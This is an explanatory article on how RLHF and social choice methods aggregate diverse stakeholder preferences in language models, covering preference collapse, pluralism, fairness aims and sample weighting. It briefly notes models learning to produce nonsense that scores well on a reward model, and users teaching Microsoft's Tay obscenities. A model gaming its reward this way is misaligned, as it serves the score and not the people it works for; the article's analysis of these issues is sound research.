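# Proportional representation of stakeholder preferences in the design of AI systems

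## How training on pooled preferences favours the majority

Proportional representation in AI design is the principle that a group's share of influence over a system's behaviour, or of satisfaction with the result, should be about the same as its share of the population. The population consists of the system's stakeholders, meaning anyone with a claim to influence it, including its users, the people its outputs affect, the companies that develop and deploy it, and regulators. The principle comes from electoral politics, where a party with 40% of the vote receives about 40% of the seats. Much of the work on applying it to AI concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A single model may answer millions of people who want different things from it, including in its tone, the length of its answers, and how it handles politics, religion or risky requests.

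Developers first train a language model to predict text, using a vast body of writing. The model can then continue almost any passage but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers use human judgements to steer it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, described as the primary strategy of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. RLHF combines the judgements of many people into a single standard of good behaviour.

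### From comparisons to a trained model

Training on preferences starts with pairwise comparisons, in which one person judges which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and each ranking yielded a comparison for every pair. At Anthropic, crowdworkers conversed with a model and chose between two replies at every turn, as described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). They could also mark how strong their preference was, but the researchers dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a rater with a moderate preference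 counted as much as one who found the other reply offensive.

Nobody can ask people about every response a model might give, so the next step generalises from the comparisons. Developers train a reward model, usually a second neural network, to give each response a numerical score. The standard recipe is the Bradley–Terry model, which takes its name from two statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that every response y has a score r(y), and that the probability of a person preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the difference between the scores:

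P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^−[r(y) − r(y′)])

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. In general, the difference between two responses' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers the first to the second. If 60% of raters prefer response y, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, so the fitted difference is ln 1.5, about 0.41. The standard reward model's inputs are the prompt and the response, with no information about the rater.

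The last step trains the language model itself. Its policy is its rule for answering: a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt. Reinforcement learning shifts this distribution towards responses that score well, while a penalty holds it back. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ reference)

The reference is the model before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the policy and reference give the same distribution of answers and grows as they drift apart. A larger β penalises drift more strongly, though some papers write β for the reciprocal, so that a larger β means a weaker penalty. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set β to 0.05. They wrote that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps it close to the sort of text on which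 the reward model was trained. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that without the penalty, models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well.

### What happens to a population that splits 60 to 40

For any one prompt, the best policy has an exact form. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives response y, and π_ref(y) for the reference model's probability. Set the derivative of the objective to zero, under the constraint that the probabilities sum to one, and the solution is

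π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains the short proof. The trained policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward, and a small β makes that exponential very steep.

Now suppose there are only two responses, A and B, and a share p of raters prefers A. The Bradley–Terry difference in scores is ln(p/(1 − p)). Divide the probability of A by the probability of B, and the exponential turns the logarithm back into odds:

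π(A)/π(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved an equivalent result that also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, the first factor is 1, and the policy's odds are the population's odds raised to the power 1/β. With p = 0.6 and β = 1, the policy gives A 60% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58 to 1, and the policy gives A about 98% of the time. The table shows how often the policy gives A for several values of p and β.

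| Raters who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98.3% | 99.97% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |

Slocum and colleagues put the usual values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the values used in practice fall at the right-hand edge of the table or beyond it. At β = 0.01, even a 51% majority's preferred response makes up 98% of the answers. With no penalty, the policy always gives the top-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) states this as a theorem and calls it "preference collapse". The penalty therefore protects the minority's response, but only slightly at the usual strengths.

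Raising β to 1 makes the policy's answers proportional to raters' preferences only if the reference model gives each answer equally often, because β controls both how widely the policy spreads its answers and how closely it sticks to the reference model. If the reference model gives B nine times as often as A, a policy trained at β = 1 gives A only 14% of the time, although 60% of raters prefer A. Proportionality also reproduces raters' mistakes. If 95% of raters pick a correct answer over a wrong one and the reference model gives both equally often, a policy trained at β = 1 gives the wrong answer 5% of the time.

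The formula describes an ideal optimum. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that real training uses a sparse sample of comparisons and one set of parameters to score every prompt, so no actual model will match the table exactly. But the direction of the effect fits what researchers have observed. Casper and colleagues collected several findings that reinforcement learning narrows the range of a model's outputs, including one that models expressed a narrow range of political views after RLHF.

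Another problem is that p measures a share of comparisons, which may differ from the share of people. The preference with the most labels wins, even if most labellers don't hold it. At one stage of the Anthropic project, Bai and colleagues found that roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers had supplied about 80% of the data.

### Emojis and parliaments

A minority can also lose its influence before the reward model is trained. *Proportional Representation for Artificial Intelligence* (Peters, 2024) gives an example in which 60% of raters strongly dislike emojis and 40% enjoy them. Several raters rank the possible responses to each prompt, and the developer combines their rankings into one collective ranking. The reward model learns only from these collective rankings. Conitzer and colleagues had suggested a procedure of this kind as an improvement on ordinary RLHF. Because the procedure treats each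 prompt separately and ignores who was outvoted on earlier ones, the 60% prevail every time, and every collective ranking disfavours emojis.

Taking a majority vote on each prompt before training is worse for the minority than the situation in the table, where the reward model learns from a 60/40 split and some value of β would in principle reproduce it. After the vote, the training data are unanimous, so p is 1 and no value of β can recover the 40%. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce their labels to a majority verdict and discard the split as noise.

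In a proportional election for a 100-seat chamber, an anti-emoji party with 60% of the vote wins 60 seats and a pro-emoji party with 40% wins 40. Prompt-by-prompt aggregation is closer to a winner-takes-all election in 100 identical districts, where the anti-emoji party wins every seat. Because a language model answers many prompts, its answers can be divided among groups of raters much as seats are divided among parties. Peters proposes treating each prompt as one round in a long series and tracking how each rater's preferences fared across rounds. He expects that under a proportional rule, the aggregated advice would favour emojis on about 40% of prompts.

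### Disagreement or noise

Favouring the majority matters because raters often disagree. Casper and colleagues found agreement rates of 63% to 77% in three early projects, where random choices would give 50%. The 63% comes from Bai and colleagues, who compared Anthropic's researchers with its crowdworkers. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues found that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group, hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare summaries of Reddit posts and found that they agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

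Suppose that two raters picked at random agree 73% of the time and that every comparison divides people to the same degree. People would then split about 84 to 16 on each comparison. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that favours neither answer, the trained model would give the minority's preferred answer about once in sixteen million responses. The agreement figures date from 2020 to 2022 and come from small groups of paid workers and researchers, so they show that disagreement is common but don't measure how much the wider public disagrees.

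Pooled comparisons also don't show why raters disagree. With a 60/40 split between responses A and B, every rater might lean slightly towards A and pick it six times out of ten, because the responses are close in quality or attention wanders. Or 60% of people could always pick A and 40% always pick B. The pooled comparisons look the same either way, so the Bradley–Terry model fits the same scores to both. In the first case there is no minority, and pushing the policy towards A is sensible, much like averaging several readings from an unreliable thermometer. In the second, pushing the policy towards A goes against the preference of 40% of people every time.

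Standard RLHF adopts the first account. It treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noisy observations of one shared standard. Pooled comparisons fit both accounts equally well, so this choice is the modeller's assumption and the data cannot justify it. Under the first account, the sharpening in the table counts as error correction, whereas under the second it counts as the exclusion of a group.

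There is evidence that some disagreement between raters is noise. When Stiennon and colleagues took the most common label from three raters instead of a single label, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. Researchers who discussed their comparisons agreed about 95% of the time, though discussion can persuade people as well as correct them. Slocum and colleagues, citing other work, attribute much of the 37% disagreement in Anthropic's data to random error. In their own experiments, a setting between standard training and full proportionality gave the best results.

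Other work treats part of the disagreement as real. *NUTMEG* (2025) introduces a statistical method that estimates each annotator's competence while retaining systematic differences between groups, on the premise that the same dataset contains both mistakes and genuine disagreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds a third possibility, that some labels reflect no underlying preference because the rater was forced to choose. It is therefore hard to defend treating all disagreement as error, including religious and political differences, or treating all of it as genuine and giving proportional weight even to accidental or arbitrary labels.

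Telling the cases apart requires several judgements from the same identifiable rater, which developers often do not publish. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) gives the example of HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset whose developers at first released only the mean of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. It also cites an analysis which found that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting who their annotators were after 2022.

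### Alignment as social choice

If some of the disagreement among raters is real, fitting a reward model amounts to holding an election under a rule that nobody openly chose. Social choice theory, which in its modern form dates from Kenneth Arrow's work in the early 1950s, is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into a collective decision. A few papers had already applied it to RLHF by 2023. In December of that year, a workshop in Berkeley brought the two fields together, and its discussions led to a position paper by Conitzer and eleven co-authors from fields including computer science, philosophy and mathematics. They asked who judges a model's outputs, by what criteria, and how developers combine the judgements, which they complained was done in a "rather intransparent or flawed" way.

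The choice of rule can decide the outcome. An example from the same paper uses one set of ballots, in which 23 voters rank three options. The Borda count, which awards points by position in each ranking, puts C first. Instant run-off voting, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and counts again, elects A. Ranked pairs, another established method, elects B.

Two surveys from 2026 start from the view that training on pooled preferences is a form of voting. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss function, the formula that training minimises, as a "hidden ballot". Halpern and colleagues set out the conditions under which Bradley–Terry training ranks responses exactly as the Borda count would. Both surveys also warn against applying theorems about voting to language models unchanged. An election has a fixed list of candidates,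 while a language model can produce endless responses, many of them near-copies, and the reward model has to score responses and prompts that no rater saw.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment, which treats disagreement as part of what a model should capture. They found that the literature often fails to separate three questions: what a model should do with disagreement, whose preferences set the standard, and what evidence would show that the model has succeeded.

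## Choosing what should be proportional

A designer who wants to give a 40% minority its share must first decide what the minority should get 40% of. Wu and Bodhwani use the example of a city that is considering more car-free streets. In their hypothetical population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access. A designer could divide four different things among these groups:

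- The frequency of answers. Over many requests, the model recommends broad expansion 50% of the time, exemptions 30% of the time and no change 20% of the time.
- The content of a single answer. Every user reads about all three positions, and each position gets space or emphasis in line with its support.
- Satisfaction over a series of decisions. The 20% may lose on car-free streets, but they get their way on about a fifth of all the questions that come up.
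- Places in a set of models. Out of ten models, five favour broad expansion, three favour exemptions and two favour no change.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, defined three ways for a model to be pluralistic, and Wu and Bodhwani organised their survey around them. One of these, distributional pluralism, makes the frequency of answers proportional, so that for a given prompt the model is as likely to give each response as the chosen population is. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) proposes a looser version as a training goal, requiring a policy to be "at least weakly proportional" to the sizes of the groups whose members judged the responses.

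Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model has it if its output includes every reasonable answer to a question, either as a list or as a synthesis. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The definition covers the content of a single answer but sets no weights, so a view with 50% support and a view with 20% support both only have to appear. To make the answer proportional, a designer has to add weights, for example by stating how many people hold each view.

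Steerable pluralism means that a model faithfully reflects a particular perspective when someone specifies it. In the car-free streets example, a user might ask the model to put people with limited mobility first, and the model succeeds if its answer follows that priority coherently. Steering alone does not divide influence between groups, because whoever writes the instruction picks the perspective. But a designer could build a proportional set of models by steering each copy towards one group's perspective and giving larger groups more copies.

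All three definitions concern the response to one prompt, so none covers satisfaction over a series of decisions. That idea comes from work on voting, including Peters's proposal to track how each rater fares from one prompt to the next. He also suggests using such proportional rules to merge the outputs of several language models.

A system can meet one of these standards and fail the others. A model that recommends broad expansion to half its users and something else to the rest matches how common each view is in the population, but no user learns that there are three positions. A model that only lists the three positions doesn't tell users that one has more than twice the support of another.

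### Objections to answering in proportion

Critics of distributional pluralism, the most literal form of proportional representation, have concentrated on what happens in a single conversation. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) consider the question of whether the Earth is flat or round, using figures based on a 2022 survey of American adults in which roughly 80% believed it was round, 10% believed it was flat and 10% were unsure. A model that drew its answers in these proportions would confidently tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend prefer telling every user that most people believe the Earth is round, that science supports them, and that a minority believes otherwise.

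Part of their objection applies even if every opinion is legitimate. A user who asks once hears one opinion and gets no sign that others exist. Only someone who can compare thousands of conversations can see the diversity.

Defenders can reply that some uses depend on reproducing the spread of answers. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional pluralism for simulating a population or testing a survey before giving it to real people, where a model that gave every simulated respondent the same balanced summary would be useless. They also note that Overton pluralism needs long answers, so it does not suit a system that has to output one number or choose one option. These replies succeed for simulations and short outputs, but Wagner and Abend have the stronger argument for a chatbot with room to explain a disagreement.

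Overton pluralism can create false balance, because a list of views can make a fringe position look as well supported as a mainstream one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty behind each answer, but they note that language models struggled to do this in 2024.

Another objection to distributional pluralism is that the designer must choose a target population, and Sorensen and colleagues ask what it should be for a general system such as ChatGPT. Ordinary RLHF has the same problem, since its target population is whoever happened to label the data. The lack of data is a harder objection to answer. Opinion polls cover few questions, and for most open-ended requests nobody knows how often people would give each response.

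Matching the population as a whole may also hide large errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size. In one, 80% of people prefer option A, and in the other, 20% do. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second gets the overall figure of 50% exactly right, but it is off by 60 percentage points for each group. Checking each group separately would reveal these errors, but this requires enough data on each.

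Drawing answers at random is fair only on average. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, observe that few people would toss a coin to decide which of two newlyweds should rule the household. Tossing a coin for each of the couple's many everyday decisions would be better, because the stakes are lower and the wins even out. Proportional frequencies therefore work well for frequent, minor requests but poorly for a once-in-a-lifetime medical or legal question, because the person asking may never get a second draw.

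### First choices or satisfaction

Choosing an option that everyone likes can be better than dividing outcomes in proportion to people's first choices. Suppose a population has two equal camps, one that wants A and one that wants B. Each camp values its own option at 1, the other camp's at 0, and a compromise, C, at 0.8. If the system draws from first choices in proportion, it gives A half the time and B half the time, and everyone gets 0.5 on average. If it always gives C, everyone gets 0.8.

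C is nobody's first choice, so a rule that divides answers in proportion to first choices never selects it, even though both camps would be better off with C than with a proportional split between A and B. A designer who says that each camp "should get half" therefore has to specify whether this means half of the answers or at least as much satisfaction as half of the answers would provide, which is 0.5 for each camp. Under the second definition, the designer can choose C.

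The result depends on how much people like the compromise. If both camps value C below 0.5, alternating between A and B is better for everyone. Rankings alone are not enough to determine this, because a person who ranks A first, C second and B third might value C at 0.8 or at 0.3. Compromises between written answers can also be poor. For example, a response that takes a middle position on a religious question may satisfy neither side.

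Proportional shares can still help a group reach a compromise if they serve as the fallback. *Some chance for consensus* (Heitzig and Simmons, 2010) describes ten people: six favour A, four favour B, and all ten like C almost as much as their favourite. Under majority rule, the six can insist on A. The paper proposes that each person name a consensus option on one ballot and a favourite on another. If all ten consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, a favourite ballot drawn at random decides. If C is worth 80% as much to each person as their favourite, the six compare that with a 60% chance of A and the four compare it with a 40% chance of B, so all ten have reason to name C.

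Unanimity is unrealistic in a large population, because one person can block it. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) offers a method called MaxParC, which lets voters make their support conditional. A voter who gives an option a rating of 13 approves of it only if fewer than 13% of voters don't approve of it. The method then draws one voter at random and picks the most widely approved of the options that this voter approves. It can also find a compromise between only some groups of voters. If camps of 40%, 30% and 30% each have their own favourite and the first two share a good compromise, that compromise can get a 70% chance of winning, while the third camp's favourite keeps its 30% chance.

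Heitzig and colleagues simulated almost three million decisions and scored each voter's satisfaction from 0% for their least-liked option to 100% for their favourite. Satisfaction averaged 57% when a first choice was drawn at random, 61% under MaxParC, and 67% under four common voting methods that let a majority decide. MaxParC's search for compromises therefore recovered only part of the satisfaction lost to proportionality. The size of the gap depends heavily on the preferences the researchers assumed, which affected most results more than voters' behaviour did.

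### Majority rule, the highest average and the worst-off group

Proportionality competes with three other aims. To see how they differ, take the 60/40 population again, and suppose for now that no compromise exists. Each group values its own option at 1 and the other's at 0.

| Aim | How often the system gives A | Average for the 60% | Average for the 40% | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
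| Majority rule | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Highest average satisfaction | 100% | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Proportional first choices | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Best outcome for the worst-off group | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If a compromise worth 0.8 to everyone is available, it gives both the highest average value and the best outcome for the worst-off group. Majority rule still selects A, because 60% of people prefer A to the compromise.

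The best argument for majority rule is that people who lose a vote often accept the result. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the default way of settling disagreements and notes that it works best over a range of issues, where people who lose one vote may win a later one. Its weakness is that a lasting minority, such as the raters who enjoy emojis, may never win. Heitzig and colleagues measure a group's power by how high a probability of winning the group can guarantee for its chosen option. Under majority rule, a group of 51% of voters has a power of 100%, and a group of 49% has none.

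Maximising average satisfaction, the utilitarian aim, has the advantage of counting how much people care. If 60% of people mildly prefer answer A to answer B and the other 40% find A deeply insulting, a count of heads ignores the strength of the minority's objection. But the designer must then compare the strength of different people's feelings on one scale. If the 40% report that B is worth 2 to them and the 60% report that A is worth 1, the total for every hundred people is 80 for B and 60 for A, so B wins every time. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe this susceptibility to the strong opinions of a minority as fanaticism. The utilitarian aim also rewards exaggeration, since people who overstate their feelings gain influence.

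The case for putting the worst-off group first, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls, is that no group should bear a serious loss for the convenience of others. Rawls asked which rule people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. This thought experiment does not settle the matter, because the economist John Harsanyi used it to defend the highest average. Putting the worst-off group first also ignores group size, which is a problem for AI design. If the population splits 99 to 1 and no compromise exists, the 1% gets half of all the answers, because any other division leaves one group with less than half. The outcome also depends on how the designer divides people into groups.

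The utilitarian and Rawlsian aims are the two ends of a scale. Sorensen and colleagues give a formula that combines the scores u₁ to uₙ of n people:

welfare = [(u₁^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0, the formula gives the plain average of the scores. A larger α gives more weight to low scores, and as α approaches infinity, only the lowest score counts. At α = 1, where the formula as written is undefined, it becomes the nth root of the product of the scores, known as the Nash product.

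Moore and colleagues tested whether people favour the proposal with the largest sum of benefits or the one with the largest product. In one scenario, a proposal saves two groups $101 on each medical visit and a third group of the same size $1, while another saves all three groups $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum, 203 against 153, but the equal proposal has the larger product. Across many such scenarios, participants asked for the best compromise strongly preferred the option with the larger product. This is evidence against simply adding up benefits, at least when people are thinking about compromise. But the equal proposal here is also better for the worst-off group, so we can't tell from this choice which principle a participant had in mind. In other experiments that Moore and colleagues review, people preferred the highest total to the best outcome for the worst-off.

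Designers cannot avoid the choice by asking people which aim they want, because a vote on the voting rule tends to favour majority rule. Heitzig and colleagues had 616 online participants vote in groups of five on how to divide money, first by plurality voting and then by MaxParC. When participants could pick the method, 32% chose MaxParC, although over 68% of them agreed that it was fair. People who were more likely to be in the majority were more likely to choose plurality voting, which benefits majorities and may leave minorities wanting a different rule.

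### When preferences deserve a share

All four aims assume that people's preferences should influence the answer. Coyne asks when that is true and distinguishes three roles for the annotators who judge a model's outputs.

Annotators in the role Coyne calls extension apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. His example is OpenAI's InstructGPT project, whose researchers screened applicants for agreement with their own judgements and wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Only the designers' preferences get a share in this role, so an annotator who disagrees with them has made a mistake, which they can overrule.

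Annotators can also provide evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes. If the question is factual, disagreement means somebody is wrong, and combining judgements is a way to find out who. If each annotator is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, a model that reproduced the split in their answers would also be right 70% of the time, while a majority of eleven annotators would be right about 92% of the time. If the question is what the community believes, the split is the result to report.

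In the authority role, annotators have a right to influence the system because of whom they represent, whether or not the designers agree with them. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature". He thinks they can have this authority only if they are a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has consented to follow their decisions. The table applies the three roles to Coyne's examples, assuming annotators split 70/30.

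| Question | Role | Meaning of a 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model right about a drug's dosage? | Evidence about a fact | The 30% are probably mistaken |
| Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? | Evidence about a community | Opinion in the community is divided, and the model should reflect that |
| Should the model say who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer? | Authority | Both sides have a claim to influence the policy |
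| Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Mainly extension | The designers can decide, perhaps using the split as market research |

The question in the election example has a factual answer, but Coyne treats the decision to answer or decline as a political one that needs democratic input.

Authority gives people a claim to some influence, but not necessarily to proportional influence. Even here, Coyne starts from majority rule, but he allows that a minority with very different preferences may justify extra weighting. He also mentions the view that some minorities should have influence even when they are too small to earn a seat, which would give them more than a proportional share. The case for proportionality needs a further premise, such as that the same people would otherwise lose repeatedly.

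Confusing people who have authority with people who are there to extend the staff's judgement can defeat the purpose of consulting anyone. A developer makes this mistake if it recruits a representative panel and then removes members for disagreeing with the staff.

### Falsehoods, harm, safety and taste

Suppose that 30% of people hold a false belief about the safe dose of a common drug. Under distributional pluralism, 30% of the people who ask would be told the wrong dose. Overton pluralism may not avoid the problem either, because it admits any answer that a large part of the population accepts, and 30% is a large part. The designer has to add a rule that verified answers take precedence over popular ones. The minority's belief may still matter to a reader, so the model can accurately report how many people hold it and explain why it is wrong.

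Suppose 2% of people want the model to encourage harassment of an ethnic minority. Majority rule would exclude that preference, but a proportional system would reflect it in 20,000 of every million answers. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest filtering out unreasonable answers before matching frequencies. Whether a preference is excluded has to depend on what it would do to other people, not on how many people hold it, since the same demand would be no more acceptable from 60%. The 2% can keep their share of influence over other questions. But somebody must decide which preferences to exclude, and a filter that is too broad would let the designer silence a minority that is merely unpopular.

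In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that requirements of safety, legality and privacy rule out some responses before the system weighs anything else. If the system added up scores instead, a high score for helpfulness could offset a severe violation. When a stable disagreement remains among legitimate stakeholders, the designer decides whether to preserve several positions, personalise the answer or have people take part in the decision. Bao and colleagues define legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, institutional role, expertise or accountability the decision materially affects. That definition would include the targets of harassment even if none of them used the system.

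A rule against giving instructions for making a chemical weapon works only if the model applies it every time. If 95% of people want the model to refuse and 5% want it to comply, a model following a proportional policy complies one time in twenty. Someone who sends the request twenty times then has a 64% chance of getting the instructions at least once, so the 95% get almost none of the protection they wanted. People can still disagree about what the model should refuse in less extreme cases. A developer could give groups proportional influence over writing the rule, then have the model follow the result without exception.

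Matters of taste raise none of these dangers, so proportionality does little harm there, but it is often unnecessary. With the 60/40 split over emojis, a model can satisfy everyone by asking each user or remembering their choice. When new users' tastes are unknown, always leaving emojis out will please 60% of them, while including emojis at random 40% of the time will please only 52%. Coyne would leave such questions largely to the company because it owns the product and has a reputation to protect. The minority has a stronger claim when everyone must share the same output, as when a city uses a model to write its public notices.

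## Deciding whose preferences count, and for how much

The percentage of people who hold a preference depends on which population the designer counts. In a town of 1,000, for example, 100 people might ride in driverless cars and want them to go fast, while the other 900 want them to go slowly because slower cars use less energy and pollute less. Support for speed is 100% if the designer counts only the riders, but 10% if the designer counts the whole town. The example is adapted from *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020), which cites a finding that programming alone can change a driverless car's energy efficiency by 13%.

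Baum divides the design of any system that follows society's views into three decisions: whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). Designers cannot leave these decisions to the people consulted, because somebody must first decide whom to consult. American women, for instance, got the vote when men voted to give it to them. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) agrees that social choice seems unable to settle such questions. In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum (a different Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) argue that combining people's views only moves the moral choices elsewhere and often hides them. Proportional representation, too, can divide influence only after someone has settled who has a claim and how large each claim is.

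### Who belongs to the population

Users are the easiest group to reach, and a chatbot's tone and the length of its answers mostly affect them. But if a car learns its driving style only from its occupants, the preferences of other people who breathe its exhaust are left out. Users who interact with a system more can also have more influence on it. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter, and a vocal minority taught it obscenities. Baum calls this the "vote early and often" principle. Counting each user once would have reduced the minority's influence, if Microsoft could detect fake accounts.

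Conitzer and colleagues start from a wider population, everyone the system will affect. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) also counts people affected indirectly, but nobody has a list of them. *Relative Principals* adds that the overlap between people's preferences shrinks rapidly as the population grows. This makes it harder for a designer to find an answer acceptable to everyone, but it strengthens the case for dividing influence.

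The citizens of one country are a more practical choice, since a country has a census to sample from and institutions that can answer for the result. This choice suits a system that a government runs for its own public, but it is harder to defend for a chatbot with users all over the world. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) says that AI companies exercise "private, unaccountable sovereignty" when they define appropriate behaviour for a global audience. Letting one country's citizens decide for that audience would only transfer the power from the companies to those citizens.

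Including everyone means including those who cannot fill in a survey. According to Baum, about a quarter of living people are under 15. He also considers future generations, animals and AI systems themselves. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that dedicated representatives could speak for small children and animals. Numbers are a harder problem, because future people may vastly outnumber the living and anyone can copy an AI system. Equal shares for all of them would leave living humans with almost no influence. A designer who wants to protect future people might do better to set a limit on pollution than to give them a share of the vote.

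Dividing influence by headcount gives people a reason to change the headcount. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that someone could shift society's combined values by changing who makes up society, with fertility policy or genocide as the extreme cases.

### What earns a larger share

The simplest rule gives each person one share. It has a property social choice theorists call anonymity, which means that the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. The rule's advantage is that nobody has to judge whose claim is worth more. In the town, the riders get 10% of the influence over speed, whether they travel daily or once a year.

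Weighting by stake corrects for this by giving more weight to people the decision affects more. If speed matters nine times as much to each rider as to each other resident, the 100 riders have as much influence as the other 900. The designer has to estimate that ratio. Asking people how much they care rewards exaggeration, so observable measures such as hours of travel or distance from the road are safer, although choosing among them is itself a judgement. Some people also hold values they refuse to trade off. Baum imagines one person who thinks heavy pollution must never be allowed and another who thinks nobody may restrict how people drive. Taken literally, both have infinite stakes, and any cap on the weights misrepresents them.

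Expertise is a good basis for weights when a question has a right answer. Suppose judges choose between two answers that are equally likely beforehand, and they make mistakes independently. If judge i is right with probability pᵢ, the most accurate vote gives that judge a weight of ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). A judge who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one expert outvotes five of the others. Conitzer and colleagues point to this kind of weighted voting and note that evaluators who influence one another should not count as fully independent. A pharmacologist therefore deserves extra weight on drug dosages. The formula does not justify extra weight on whether a chatbot should discuss elections, where annotators have what Coyne calls authority.

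In commerce, influence usually depends on payment, so the customer who pays for a system configures it. That is reasonable if the choices affect only the customer, as with the tone of a company's internal assistant. But in the town, the riders pay for the journeys, so weighting preferences by payment would give them all the influence and the other 900 people no say over the pollution that affects them.

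Legal responsibility gives a party a different kind of claim to influence a system's design. A hospital that must answer for what its chatbot tells patients has good reason to insist on limits, however few people it employs. But responsibility can also restrict the responsible party. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) considers systems that owe legal duties to the people they serve, and suggests that duties such as impartiality can guide how a designer combines conflicting interests. A hospital's legal duties may therefore require it to treat its patients evenly without entitling its own preferences to extra weight.

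### When the sample does not match the population

Developers can rarely survey a whole population. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, or letting stakeholders elect representatives or delegate their right to give feedback. Most projects have instead recruited workers through online platforms such as Mechanical Turk and Upwork, where some kinds of people are much easier to find than others.

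Suppose a developer collects preferences from 1,000 people, of whom 900 come from one half of the population and 100 from the other. If 80% of the first half and 20% of the second prefer answer A, support for A is 50% in the population but 74% in the sample.

Reweighting corrects this. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. That gives each of the 900 a weight of about 0.56 (0.5/0.9) and each of the 100 a weight of 5 (0.5/0.1). Each group then has a total weight of 500, and the estimate returns to 50%. When training a reward model, the developer can multiply each comparison's contribution by the rater's weight divided by the number of comparisons that rater made, so that prolific raters do not count extra.

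The price is precision. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size:

effective size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (900 × 0.56² + 100 × 5²), or about 360. The developer has paid 1,000 people but gets the precision of an unweighted sample of about 360. For an evenly divided question, the 95% margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 5. Each of the 100 also counts nine times as much as each of the 900, so a careless rater among the 100 distorts the result nine times as much.

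Reweighting works only if the people in the sample resemble the rest of their group. If older people are under-represented, and the survey reached only those who do paid tasks online, reweighting amplifies the views of unusual older people. Reweighting also can't correct for a group that has no members in the sample.

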